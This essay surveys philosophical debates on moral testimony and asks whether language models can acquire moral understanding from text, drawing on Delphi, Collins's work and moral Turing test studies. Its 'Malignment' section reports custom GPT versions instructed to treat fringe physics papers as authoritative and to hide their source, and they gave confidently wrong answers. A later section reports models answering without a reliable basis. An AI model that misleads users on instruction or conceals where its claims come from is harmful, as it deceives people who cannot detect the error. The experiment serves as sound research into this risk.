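Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines Google Morals, a phone app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. A user wondering whether to eat a steak types in a query and gets a verdict. Howell doesn't mind depending on the map app, but he thinks something is wrong with depending on Google Morals.

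Howell defines deference as forming and keeping a belief because someone else holds it. If a friend's remark makes you see for yourself why a joke was cruel, you are not deferring. Some deference on moral questions is harmless because it really concerns facts, such as how much an animal suffers. Howell finds it somewhat more troubling when a believer asks her priest to apply values they already share, for example when honesty seems to conflict with honouring her parents. He is most troubled when the adviser supplies a value that the person didn't have before.

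Howell thinks that our inability to tell who the moral experts are doesn't fully explain the unease, because it would remain even if we knew the app was reliable. It also remains when the adviser is oneself. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably trust his former self. But if he has also forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems a mistake to readopt the belief for that reason.

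### Knowledge without understanding

Hills accepts that testimony can pass on moral knowledge. She argues that it usually can't pass on moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong, and she treats this grasp as a set of abilities. Take a mother who understands that she shouldn't read her daughter's diary because it is private. On Hills's account, in the right circumstances she can:

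1. follow someone else's explanation of why reading it is wrong;
2. explain this in her own words;
3. conclude that reading it is wrong from the information that it is private;
4. draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as the private messages on her daughter's phone;
5. give the right reason when she hears only that reading the diary is wrong;
6. give the right reason when she hears only that reading the messages is wrong.

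A mother who has been told not to read her child's diary, but doesn't understand why, might look through the child's phone the next day with a clear conscience. Hills compares the abilities involved in moral understanding to know-how, such as swimming, which people learn by practice and can seldom pick up from an explanation.

Hills values moral understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly. It also allows them to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, which philosophers call morally worthy action. Kant's shopkeeper gives the correct change out of self-interest, so his action is right but not worthy. Hills thinks the same of a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him to. Hills therefore thinks a virtuous person will tend not to rely on bare testimony, but will happily talk a problem through with others. Hills makes exceptions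 for children, and for adults who would judge badly on their own.

The best reply is that believing reliable testimony doesn't take away any understanding a person already has. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that it may even protect that understanding, by removing doubts that would have led the person to change a correct view. The value of understanding is a good reason to try to understand what one has been told, but not a reason to reject it.

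Howell also argues that understanding can't be all that is missing. His character Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask Google whether causing needless pain is bad. Once he has a few such answers, he can derive and explain everything else. He seems to have the abilities on Hills's list, but something is badly wrong with him. Another character, Ursula, by contrast, reliably does the right thing, feels as she should and gives good advice, but is poor at explaining any of it. Hills could say that Urkel doesn't understand why pain is bad, but Howell answers that few of us could explain that either. Many people imagine a language model as being much like Urkel.

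### Bypassing character

Howell's own explanation is about character. He follows Julia Annas in treating a virtue as a reliable disposition to act and feel in certain ways, and adds that a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and actions support one another. A generous woman gives, is glad to give, and believes she should. A belief she got from an app would not come from her generosity and might not strengthen it.

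Needing to ask can itself reveal a fault. If someone has to look up whether suffering is bad, we suspect that he lacks more than information. The answer may not correct the fault, since a psychopath could learn from Google Morals that suffering is bad and remain indifferent to it. He might also fail to notice when his new belief conflicted with his old ones, which would make his praise and blame unpredictable to other people. Howell still thinks people often should defer, because otherwise they may do something worse, but that it would have been better if they hadn't needed to.

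Hills replies that beliefs from other sources can be just as isolated. For example, someone may "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. She also suggests that a true belief taken on trust could be the first step towards a better character. Howell can agree, because on his definition a belief is no longer deferential once the person's own feelings and other beliefs sustain it. His objection then applies only to moral beliefs that never gain this support, so it need not apply to a learner that gets all its beliefs from other people.

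### Feeling and acquaintance

It is ordinary to say "The stadium is on 21st Street. Ruth told me," or to take Ruth's word for the meaning of a Spanish word. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, points out that it is strange to say "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me." It is just as strange to call a painting beautiful because Ruth said so, although no morally worthy action is at stake. Fletcher therefore concludes that Hills has identified only part of the problem.

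Fletcher traces the rest to the way moral judgements are connected with attitudes such as anger, guilt and resentment, which are hard to form on someone's word alone. We form these attitudes in response to what a thing seems to be like, as when we resent a colleague for leaving us to do his share of the work. We feel that their objects deserve them, and we can't adopt them at will, even for a reward. In one of Fletcher's examples, a friend says "my cousin did something immoral" and is then interrupted. The listener may believe her but has nothing definite to be angry about. Fletcher thinks this explanation is compatible with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts.

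Laura Callahan thinks feeling is part of understanding, so someone who isn't moved by a moral reason could have all six of Hills's abilities and still not fully understand it. Other pessimists appeal to acquaintance. A person who has only heard that a remark was cruel hasn't encountered its cruelty as someone in the room did, just as a person who has only read reviews of a painting hasn't seen it.

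But bare testimony can produce feelings. If a trusted friend warns you that a man at a party is vile, you will probably dislike him before he speaks, and this can be reasonable. Testimony is also seldom as bare as in Fletcher's example. Without the interruption, the friend would have said what her cousin did, and the listener could easily have become angry. Much of the difficulty comes from how little a bare verdict tells the listener.

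### Authenticity

Andreas Mogensen thinks the unease about relying on moral testimony comes from an ideal of authenticity, not from concerns about understanding or character. On this ideal, people's moral convictions are part of who they are, so someone who borrows her convictions is not living as herself. Borrowing a belief about train times raises no such problem, because it isn't part of anyone's identity. Mogensen is less certain that the ideal is worth having. A slaveholder who lived by his own sincere convictions, for example, would do better to adopt someone else's.

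Howell considers the related complaint that deference compromises a person's autonomy. He replies that people can freely choose to defer and then freely decide whether to act on what they have learned. This is a good answer about freedom, but it doesn't fully address the worry about authenticity, because a person could freely choose to live by convictions that aren't her own.

### The case for taking someone's word

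*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that there is any general problem with relying on moral testimony. It starts with an ordinary case of advice, in which a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They know that these parents would be happy to pay, so they aren't asking about anyone's feelings. But it is in their interest to think the request fair, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust.

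People also ask for advice because someone else is better at making a particular distinction, such as between teasing and bullying. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which improves with experience. In an example that Hills takes from Karen Jones, a man called Peter opposes sexism but is bad at spotting its less obvious forms. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why. Nobody would object if a doctor consulted a colleague about an X-ray for the same reasons, either because the patient is her friend or because the colleague has seen more X-rays.

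Hills distinguishes moral advice, which people weigh for themselves, from testimony, which they simply believe. Sliwa replies that a biased person perhaps should not weigh what he has heard any further, because he might talk himself out of it.

Sliwa offers other explanations for the troubling examples. Sam sees a child drowning and rings a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. We are disturbed that Sam doesn't know the answer, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask. Eleanor gives up her belief that eating meat is acceptable because a friend tells her it is wrong. Her case is troubling because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and another friend might have told her the opposite. She is like the owner of a disputed Monet who believes whichever expert he happens to ask. Other cases are troubling because people ask for advice only so that they can blame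 the adviser if things go badly.

Lewis (2020) argues that explanations like Sliwa's, even taken together, don't account for every troubling case. Howell's Google Morals app is a good test, because Howell assumes that its answers are right and a conscientious user has no bad motive for consulting it. If the question is also hard enough to excuse the user's ignorance, none of Sliwa's explanations applies. Some people will still feel uneasy, but perhaps only because they can't imagine trusting such an app.

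David Enoch accepts that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, but in *Moral Deference* he argues that it is sometimes a duty. He claims that, other things being equal, we ought to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. Sometimes we can reduce that risk by following the judgement of another person, because she is more likely than we are to judge correctly.

Suppose a doctor has to decide when to override the wishes of confused patients. She decides correctly in seven cases out of ten, and a colleague would in nine. If she relies on her own judgment instead of deferring to her colleague, she will wrong two more patients in every ten. A pessimist can reply that a doctor who always defers will never learn to judge well. That is a reason for her to practise, but preferably on cases where her colleague can stop her from harming anyone.

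Enoch argues that moral deference seems fishy because of the emotions that often accompany moral judgements. These emotions are directed at what is good or bad about a situation, such as a patient's fear, rather than at wrongness in the abstract. A person who defers may want very much to avoid doing wrong without responding to the fear at all. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about any opaque evidence in ethics, such as a lamp that somehow lit up whenever an act was wrong.

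The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Howell agrees that people should often defer to others on moral questions, and Enoch agrees that something may be missing in a person who does. Neither doubts that someone can learn correct verdicts from other people. For language models, the disagreement that matters is about what else a learner can get from words.

### A machine trained on verdicts

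The adults in these examples already have moral lives and take someone's word on one more question. A learner that gets its whole ethics from other people's words is in a more extreme position, especially if those words are verdicts without reasons.

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, came close to that position. The institute's researchers took a language model already trained on general text and trained it further on about 1.7 million moral judgements from ordinary people. Users typed in an action and received a short verdict, such as "it's rude". Delphi could often take account of circumstances. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong. In the researchers' own tests, human judges accepted up to 92% of its answers.

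Members of the public soon found worse ones. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. When the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save another, Delphi's answer was no. The answer changed to yes for saving 100 people, then back to no for saving 101. Someone who understood why saving 100 people might justify a killing would not change their mind because one more person would be saved. At least in this case, Delphi lacked the fourth ability on Hills's list, although it had a very large stock of verdicts that people accepted.

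Delphi is imperfect evidence about learning from verdicts. Some of its successes may be due to its initial training on general text, and some of its failures to its being a weak model by current standards. But all the pessimists' objections apply to it. The judgements it was trained on came without explanations, and a label such as "it's wrong" gives a learner little to respond to emotionally.

### Reasons, worked cases and stories

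People usually give one another reasons as well as verdicts. Sliwa points out that when we tell someone an act is wrong because it is cruel, they may learn both that it is wrong and why. Jones and Schroeter (2014) defend their earlier claims that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons and that people can then act for those reasons. They report that Hills accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because knowing a reason isn't the same as understanding it.

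A mother who can only repeat "because it's private" knows a reason, but to understand it she must also be able to apply it to the phone. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is cooperative and the listener does more than defer. So the objection about understanding doesn't rule out learning from reasons, but the learner must show that it can apply them to new cases. Reasons also weaken Howell's objection, because they connect moral beliefs and make conflicts between them easier to notice.

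Worked cases, in which someone describes a situation and reasons through to a judgement, are better still. They resemble a series of X-rays with a specialist's comments. Hills says that moral understanding takes practice, and pretraining provides practice of a kind, because the model has to predict how each discussion will continue. For example, when a discussion moves from a private diary to a private phone, a model that has learned how the two cases are connected will predict the text better. But training rewards the model just as much for predicting a common bad argument, so predicting well doesn't guarantee that it has learned to prefer good reasons.

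Stories do most to answer the objection about feeling. They supply the details that Fletcher's friend had no time to give, and a reader can be angry on Jim's behalf without having met him. But this works because the reader can already feel anger. If a model has no feelings, a longer story gives it only more information. Sliwa also argues, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that Hills's list can't account for the importance of first-personal experience in achieving moral understanding. A novel about humiliation may teach more to a reader who has been humiliated than to one who, like a model, has only the novel.

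The worry that moral views learned from others are inauthentic is hard to state for a model. Borrowed convictions are inauthentic because they replace a person's own, but a model has no convictions before training. After training, its moral views may be as much its own as anything else about it. Those views also come from millions of writers who disagreed with one another, so the model can't have adopted all of their views.

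### What children learn by being told

Children hear a great deal about right and wrong before they can work any of it out for themselves. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* describes deference as a necessary part of moral education. If most children still grow up ethically competent, then starting from other people's words doesn't prevent ethical competence.

Howell agrees that children must defer, but he suspects that telling them what is right plays a smaller part in their upbringing than it seems to. Parents mostly encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, hoping their children will acquire the right drives and feelings. They would be disappointed if a grown-up daughter still thought lying was wrong only because they had said so.

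A child who snatches a toy sees the other child cry, and later somebody snatches a toy from her. When her father asks "How would you like it?", the question works because she knows she wouldn't. The way children learn ethics is therefore good evidence that words can teach a lot to someone who already has feelings and a life with other people, but much weaker evidence about a learner that has only the words.

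Post-training weakens the contrast, since its rewards work somewhat like parents' encouragement, and developers can also train a model on explanations of why one reply is better than another. But a child who gets into trouble for lying usually feels something about it, and her parents are partly trying to shape those feelings. Rewards can change a model's replies whether or not it feels anything.

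### Whether competence without feeling would refute sentimentalism

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement rests on feeling. In his Cosmos Institute essay, Lazar asks whether a morally competent system without feelings would be a counterexample. That depends on how moral judgement is supposed to rest on feeling.

Some sentimentalists hold that a moral judgement is a feeling, such as disapproval. They could say that a system without feelings makes no moral judgements, however good its answers are, and that its apparent competence is only moral performance. No test of its answers could prove them wrong. But if the system kept finding the right reasons in unfamiliar cases, they would have to explain what a feeling adds to making a judgement, as distinct from caring about the judgement once it is made.

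Sedgwick's *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation* describes a milder version, in which judging an act wrong is equivalent to believing that guilt would be a fitting response to it. A system could presumably believe this without ever feeling guilty, just as a colour-blind man can believe that his tie is red.

A sentimentalist could also borrow Collins's distinction between the bodies that shape a community's language and the body of each learner. Moral concepts might likewise depend on a community's feelings without every learner having to share them. A competent model that had learned from human writing would not be a counterexample to this view, because the writers had the feelings. A counterexample would be a system that arrived at something like human morality without learning from creatures that feel.

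The most vulnerable version holds that each individual needs moral feelings to tell right from wrong. Psychopathic offenders' success at sorting familiar wrongs already counts somewhat against it. A competent model would be a stronger counterexample if it really had no feelings.

Lazar also raises the opposite possibility, that sentimentalism might gain support if a model's moral judgements turned out to involve circuits that function like emotions. Finding such circuits would not be enough, because any system that predicts human writing well has to keep track of emotions, since a frightened character speaks differently from a guilty one. A more informative test would be to suppress the circuits and see whether the model's moral judgements got worse while its other reasoning stayed the same. If they did, sentimentalists would still have to decide whether a state that functions like guilt,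 but that perhaps nobody feels, is the kind of feeling they mean.

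## Whether training on text amounts to immersion in moral life

If Collins and Evans are right about people, there seems to be a short argument that a language model could understand moral life without taking part in it:

1. A learner can come to understand a practice through immersion in its language alone.
2. Training immerses a language model in more language about moral life than any person ever meets.
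3. So a language model can come to understand moral life.

Collins supplied the first premise himself, but he rejects the conclusion because he doesn't think training is immersion.

No one disputes that large language models train on far more language than a person hears in a lifetime. Google reportedly trained PaLM 2, a 2023 model, on 3.6 trillion words or pieces of words, according to *Amplifying Limitations, Harms and Risks of Large Language Models* (2023). Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 80 years would hear fewer than 600 million.

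The first premise is less secure than it looks, because all the evidence Collins and Evans offer for it comes from people. Collins already knew how to take a hint and when to trust a colleague before he began talking with the physicists. Nobody has shown that the premise holds for a learner that starts without any practices.

### What children learn before they can read

Collins set out his main objection in 2024. He divides socialisation into three stages. In the family, children learn to speak and acquire moral concepts. At school, they learn to read and write and meet their first technical ideas. Later, in higher education or an apprenticeship, they learn a specialist's language and skills. A model learns from writing, so its training starts partway through the school stage and skips the family stage, in which people acquire their moral foundations.

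Moral concepts also fill the writing that a model learns from, so Collins has to explain why early childhood matters. His explanation, which he presents as speculation, is that babies learn to tell the truth by learning to name things, and he considers this the first step towards a moral sense. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time, which teaches a baby that the world is stable and that some descriptions of it are correct. This works because a family is a small, trusting group that keeps most other opinions out. The internet has no such filter, and people with extreme views are often the most active there.

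Collins uses a thought experiment to argue that models' upbringing, and not just their lack of consciousness, helps explain why they go wrong. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who gets the whole internet in place of a family. The baby would be conscious, but he thinks it would form no stable picture of the world, because nothing would guide it in what to take seriously.

This is persuasive about the baby, who could read only a tiny and arbitrary part of the internet, but less so about a model trained on a large share of it. Collins says that models write good English because nearly everyone whose writing they learn from is fluent. By the same reasoning, they should learn the parts of a moral code on which nearly all writers agree, such as that it is wrong to torment a child for fun. He counts both language and the moral code as basic ubiquitous expertise, so he needs to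 explain why text would convey one and not the other.

His best reason is that much everyday writing is abusive or dishonest. But people who insult strangers online rarely write that cruelty is good, and they often accuse the stranger of it. Text records both how people behave and the standards they use to condemn one another. A model can learn both from pretraining, and post-training then strongly influences which its answers follow.

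### What physicists know about a paper they haven't read

Collins's other objection is that the most important talk is spoken. Someone who reads journals alone has only primary source knowledge, and Collins and Thorne place language models in much the same position. Their main example is a paper by a physics professor, which argued that the standard kind of gravitational-wave detector could not do its job. Collins sent it to a small group of physicists in the field. One called it "professionally done", but they all chose not to study it further.

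Collins listed eight reasons, drawn partly from their replies. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never seen a similar article by him. The author had few scientific accomplishments. The journal's contributors mostly cited one another, something about the style was off, and attacks on relativity were long out of date. Collins added that their training had already directed their attention elsewhere.

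Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking in small groups, and that language models don't take part in these conversations. They concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources. This is a large concession, because many of the criteria leave traces in print, such as who cites whom and what else an author has published. They reply that a model relying on these traces would treat whatever is rare as wrong, and so would dismiss every new idea. Physicists run some of the same risk, and one admitted that he might be missing "an unknown Einstein". But physicists will also consider a wild idea if they respect the person proposing it.

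A more informative question is whether models actually judge physics badly. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of models to write up, for a physics journal, a supposed LIGO discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of ten spiralling together. Only one or two models noticed that the neutron star was too heavy, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected the system, because a black hole that heavy would produce waves of too low a frequency. Collins, who isn't a physicist, devised the question. The models' errors are the sort he would expect from a learner that had only read about the field, although the prompt asked for a write-up and not for an opinion on whether the discovery was credible.

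Collins and Thorne also tried a puzzle that depends on what people want. In April 2025 they gave 20 models, including ChatGPT o3, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the players have survived an apocalypse. One box contains a car and the other two contain goats. All 20 models advised the contestant to switch boxes, which improves the chance of winning the car. The researchers also put the question to people and kept ten of their 14 replies. All ten raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

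The comparison was not quite fair, because Collins and Thorne had just explained the original puzzle to the people, which made the apocalypse stand out, and they discarded two replies that gave no reasons. The contrast is still striking, and it matters for ethics because a good judge has to notice when circumstances have changed what people need. Collins and Thorne expect models to solve this puzzle once people have written about it, so testing whether models have become better at noticing such changes would require new puzzles.

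One puzzle from 2025 can't establish their general claim that models fail whenever a question is truly new. They make an exception for fields in which researchers hardly disagree about procedure, so a machine's discovery in such a field would not refute their claim. They put policy questions such as Covid lockdowns at the other extreme, because the answers depend on moral codes and social understanding, which a model has only in the form found in the written record.

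### Malignment

Alignment is the adjustment of a model to fit acceptable values. Collins and colleagues coined the word "malignment" for the use of alignment to promote harmful or misleading views. To demonstrate the danger, they set up two custom versions of ChatGPT, both running GPT-5.1, and gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive for physics outside the mainstream. One set was about gravitational waves, and the other was about the fine structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but can't derive from theory. They instructed both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and nobody had to retrain the model.

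The team's two physicists set five questions about the constant and six about gravitational waves, and the experts marked the full answers out of ten. Every answer from ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10. The fringe version answered yes when asked whether the constant could be derived from the best way of packing objects together, and both markers gave that answer 0. None of its answers about gravitational waves scored above 2. Collins and colleagues believe lay readers wouldn't see the difference. They didn't test any lay readers, but the non-physicists on the team say they couldn't have seen it themselves.

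Collins and Thorne extend this argument to values. Everyday writing contains so much racism and misogyny that developers have to correct models after training, and anyone who can remove malign material can also insert it. If this is easy in physics, they argue, it could be done in any domain. In spring 2025 they began watching for a real case by asking a panel of models that included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 whether vaccines cause autism. Every answer was no, and they plan to keep asking in case political pressure or a flood of new papers changes that.

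The experiment with GPT-5.1 is good evidence that a fluent answer doesn't reveal whose views it expresses. It isn't evidence that the model can't tell fringe physics from the mainstream, because the ordinary version told them apart and the custom versions had instructions to ignore the difference. A physicist hired to write as though the ten papers were true could give the same answers while knowing they weren't. But a decent person would refuse some jobs of this kind. The equivalent test in ethics would be to give a model ten essays defending cruelty, tell it to treat them as authoritative, and see whether it advised users accordingly.

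In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Paul Newbury and Evans published a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models, all of which they trace to where models get their information. Three are failures of reflexivity, such as not considering whether one knows enough to answer. Four arise from how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) reports that the paper describes people as having a "classroom sensibility", a sense of when the evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty, and models as having a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

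The paper gives an example of each failure, which shows that the failure happens but not how often, or whether the next model will have it too. The response imperative may also result as much from post-training as from the lack of a childhood. If raters prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", a model will learn to give one, but developers could reward admitting ignorance instead.

### What a model can learn from records of talk

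Other researchers have found that models get more out of text than Collins's account would suggest. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding sets out three conditions a system must meet to have tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense. Its inputs and outputs must mean something. It must process inputs with related meanings through a common internal cause, rather than merely memorising each one. And those inputs must share some property that leads the system to treat them alike. Davies thought neural networks would fail the last condition, because they represent a word such as "coffee" differently in every context. Budding replies that language models represent similar inputs in similar ways, and that this similarity is enough if it leads the model to process them in the same way.

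Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of language models, including the early model GPT-J. They could change a single stored fact, for example so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts alone. If the model had memorised separate sentences, the edit would have affected only one of them. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread or altered unrelated facts, and a later study found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the common cause may not be where Meng's team thought.

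The same structure would be worth looking for in ethics. If a model had a single concept of betrayal, one edit should change its verdicts on unfaithful husbands, informers and disloyal business partners. But people have written down the Eiffel Tower's location many times, so the model's knowledge of it is tacit only in how the model stores it. Collins is concerned with what people have never written down.

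Much text consists of people correcting one another, and this may teach things that good examples don't. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, trained small networks of the same general type as language models to find routes across a grid where some squares carried a penalty. One group learned only from an expert's routes. Another learned from records in which a novice blundered onto penalty squares and an expert then took over. When the test began on a penalty square, the networks trained only on expert routes failed to find a way out, because experts never get into that position. The networks trained on corrections sometimes succeeded.

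However, the networks trained on corrections didn't learn to avoid the squares that carried a penalty in the first place. Labeling each move as the novice's or the expert's largely solved this problem. When purely expert routes made up only 0.5% of the training data, networks trained with labels and prompted to continue as the expert found the best route about 30% of the time, while networks trained without labels almost never did.

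The parallel with ethics is appealing because internet forums contain many exchanges in which people are criticised for behaving badly, and these would teach a model more about how to apologise than the lives of the saints would. The result also gives Collins some support. Without labels, the networks produced expert behaviour only about as often as it occurred in the data, and he fears the same will happen when a model learns from everyone's opinions at once. Moral writing contains some clues about whom to believe, as when a reply makes someone back down, but the person who backs down is sometimes right. The grid had a correct answer and an undisputed expert, and Yu and colleagues say that researchers still need to test their findings on natural language.

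Post-training also adds correction from people. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied whether people's choices can teach a model standards that nobody has stated. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including votes on jokes, prizes for stories and decisions to accept scientific papers. They compared models that predicted these judgements from the best explicit criteria they could find with models trained directly on the texts and judgements. The directly trained models did better in every field. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judging, which Spangher and colleagues connect with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. They say they have only ruled out other explanations and have not shown that the gap consists of such knowledge.

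If their interpretation is right, a model can pick up some of a community's unstated standards without hearing its members talk, which would be a serious problem for the claim that spoken immersion is necessary. But none of the seven fields was ethics, and the preferences people can't explain include prejudice and a liking for flattery as well as good judgement. This feedback is also thinner than a friend's correction, because a rater need not explain why they prefer one reply to another and hasn't been hurt by the bad one. Spangher and colleagues add that developers now improve models mainly through written principles, scoring guides and automatic checks, and they found that emphasising stated criteria made a model lose some of the unstated ones.

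### Whose moral life the text records

Collins's best examples come from a small profession whose members say a great deal that they never publish. A physicist's remark over coffee about a rival's paper, for example, may never reach print. Moral life has no such closed group, and a woman who thinks her sister has treated her unfairly can tell thousands of strangers about it online. The argument from unwritten talk is therefore weaker in ethics than in physics, although Collins and Thorne say that it applies to every kind of knowledge.

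The objection still has some force, because people write about moral life mostly when something has gone wrong. Hardly anyone posts about keeping an ordinary promise. A family may settle with a glance across the table whose turn it is to visit a grandfather, and nobody records it. Novels make up for some of this, but a model's training text probably contains far more quarrels, relative to ordinary consideration, than a child sees in a reasonably happy home.

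Some people's lives are also written about far more than others', and most leading models learn mainly from English. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 openly available models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families in six languages. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' judgements in each language with those of people who speak it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Even on a set of Chinese dilemmas, the models did slightly better in Russian than in Chinese.

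The reasons that models gave differed less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues found that one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, relied mainly on weighing consequences in its explanations in every language except Hindi, where duty was more prominent. Across the models, the values associated with their decisions only occasionally matched those of the language's speakers. Someone who asks for moral advice in Arabic may thus get much the same moral ideas as someone who asks in English.

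A low score in Hindi could simply mean that these fairly small models read Hindi badly. Researchers could check by translating the Hindi dilemmas into English and comparing the models' answers with the Hindi speakers' original judgements. If agreement rose sharply, the problem would be the models' grasp of Hindi rather than their moral judgement. Until someone does this, the results show that the models serve some speakers worse, but not exactly why.

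On Collins's account, a moral code belongs to a particular society, and fluency in one doesn't bring fluency in another. A model trained mostly on English would then resemble someone who grew up in one country and has read widely about the rest. At best, the argument from interactional expertise would show that the model understands the moral life of the people who wrote most of its training text.

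### Whether current systems are still language-only

Many current systems also learn from pictures and speech, use other software, and converse with millions of people. Collins allowed in 2024 that models might one day understand speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire an equivalent of primary socialisation. He and Thorne now imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists, where it could learn from their talk as Collins did over 45 years. Like him, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They insist that the exposure would have to be structured, like that of a child who learns first from family and only later from strangers. They think a model that learned continually from everybody's speech would be dangerous, because no group would control what went in. So Collins objects to how models learn at present, but not to the idea that a machine could be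 socialised.

Pictures and recordings can supply some of what writing leaves out, such as the way a face falls after a careless remark, but they seldom show who was to blame. Conversation comes closer to immersion, because a user can tell a model that it has been tactless and the model can adjust its next reply. But the model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so the correction lasts only if the system stores it or the developer later trains on the conversation. A person who forgot each day's conversations overnight would find it hard to become part of a group. Most users also come to a chatbot for help and don't have to live with it afterwards, as a family does with a tactless relative.

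Models depart most clearly from language alone when they use software. A model that manages someone's correspondence can reveal a secret to the wrong person, which does real harm even if the model only produced words. But the model learns from the episode only if somebody trains it on the results.

These additions make the original argument harder to test. If a model that has learned from pictures, ratings and errands shows good moral understanding, its success won't prove that language alone was enough. If it fails, Collins can't attribute the failure simply to learning from text. The clearest test would give the same unfamiliar moral cases to two models of the same size and design, one trained only on text and the other also on images, speech and people's corrections. If the text-only model did just as well, that would seriously weaken the claim that moral understanding requires more than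 reading.

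## Imitation games about ethics played by language models

Researchers can also test whether judges can tell a model's moral answers from a person's, regardless of how the model learned. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed this in 2000, when no machine could hold such a conversation. Their moral Turing test is Turing's game with the conversation restricted to morality, and a machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they would by guessing. The test is convenient because philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct, and it doesn't require them to settle that first.

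Allen, Varner and Zinser doubted the moral Turing test from the start. A conversation tests whether a machine can explain its moral judgements. That might satisfy a follower of Kant, for whom reasons are central, but a consequentialist cares about what the machine does, and young children seem able to act morally before they can explain much. So they considered a second version, in which the interrogator reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed. But the interrogator might still recognise the machine because it behaves better than people do. If one of two cashiers returns every forgotten banknote for a year, a sensible interrogator will guess that this cashier is the machine.

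They therefore suggested a comparative test, in which the interrogator says whether the machine or the person is less moral. The machine passes unless interrogators choose it significantly more often than the person. Even this may be too easy, because a machine could occasionally do something appalling and still match the person overall, and ordinary human behaviour is not a high standard. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and Diane Proudfoot contrasted it with Turing's own in 2024. Psychologists later applied the comparative test to models' statements, although its inventors had meant it for machines' actions.

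### GPT-4 against philosophy students

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic version of the test. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer for each act with the first answer that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave. They corrected the grammar of both and cut phrases such as "in my opinion", which GPT-4 used nearly every time.

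A sample of 286 American adults compared the two answers in each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that a machine had written one of them. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and agreed with them more. The largest difference was in intelligence, where the average participant chose GPT-4 about three more times than the student over the ten pairs. There was no clear difference in compassion. Only seven participants guessed that a machine was involved.

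Then the researchers told the participants about the machine and asked them to pick it out in each pair. The typical participant got seven pairs out of ten right. If there were no undecided verdicts, that would be a pass rate of about 60% on Collins and Evans's scale, close to what non-religious students in Cardiff achieved when they posed as Christians on the second visit. But Aharoni and colleagues had deliberately not asked GPT-4 to imitate a person.

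Seven in ten participants mentioned word choice as a clue, and as many mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. Aharoni and colleagues think the quality of GPT-4's answers may also have helped participants identify it, which would make this a case of what Allen, Varner and Zinser feared. The study's figures offer little support for that explanation. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers by a wider margin on the moral wrongs than on the breaches of convention, so if quality had been the main clue, they should have identified the machine more often on the moral wrongs. They identified it slightly less often, about 70% of the time compared with 73%.

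*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, also attributes the high ratings to style. The student who condemned the armed robbery wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both answers identify what is wrong with robbing someone. GPT-4's sounds more educated, but it is hard to say that it shows more moral insight.

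### Models against a professional ethicist

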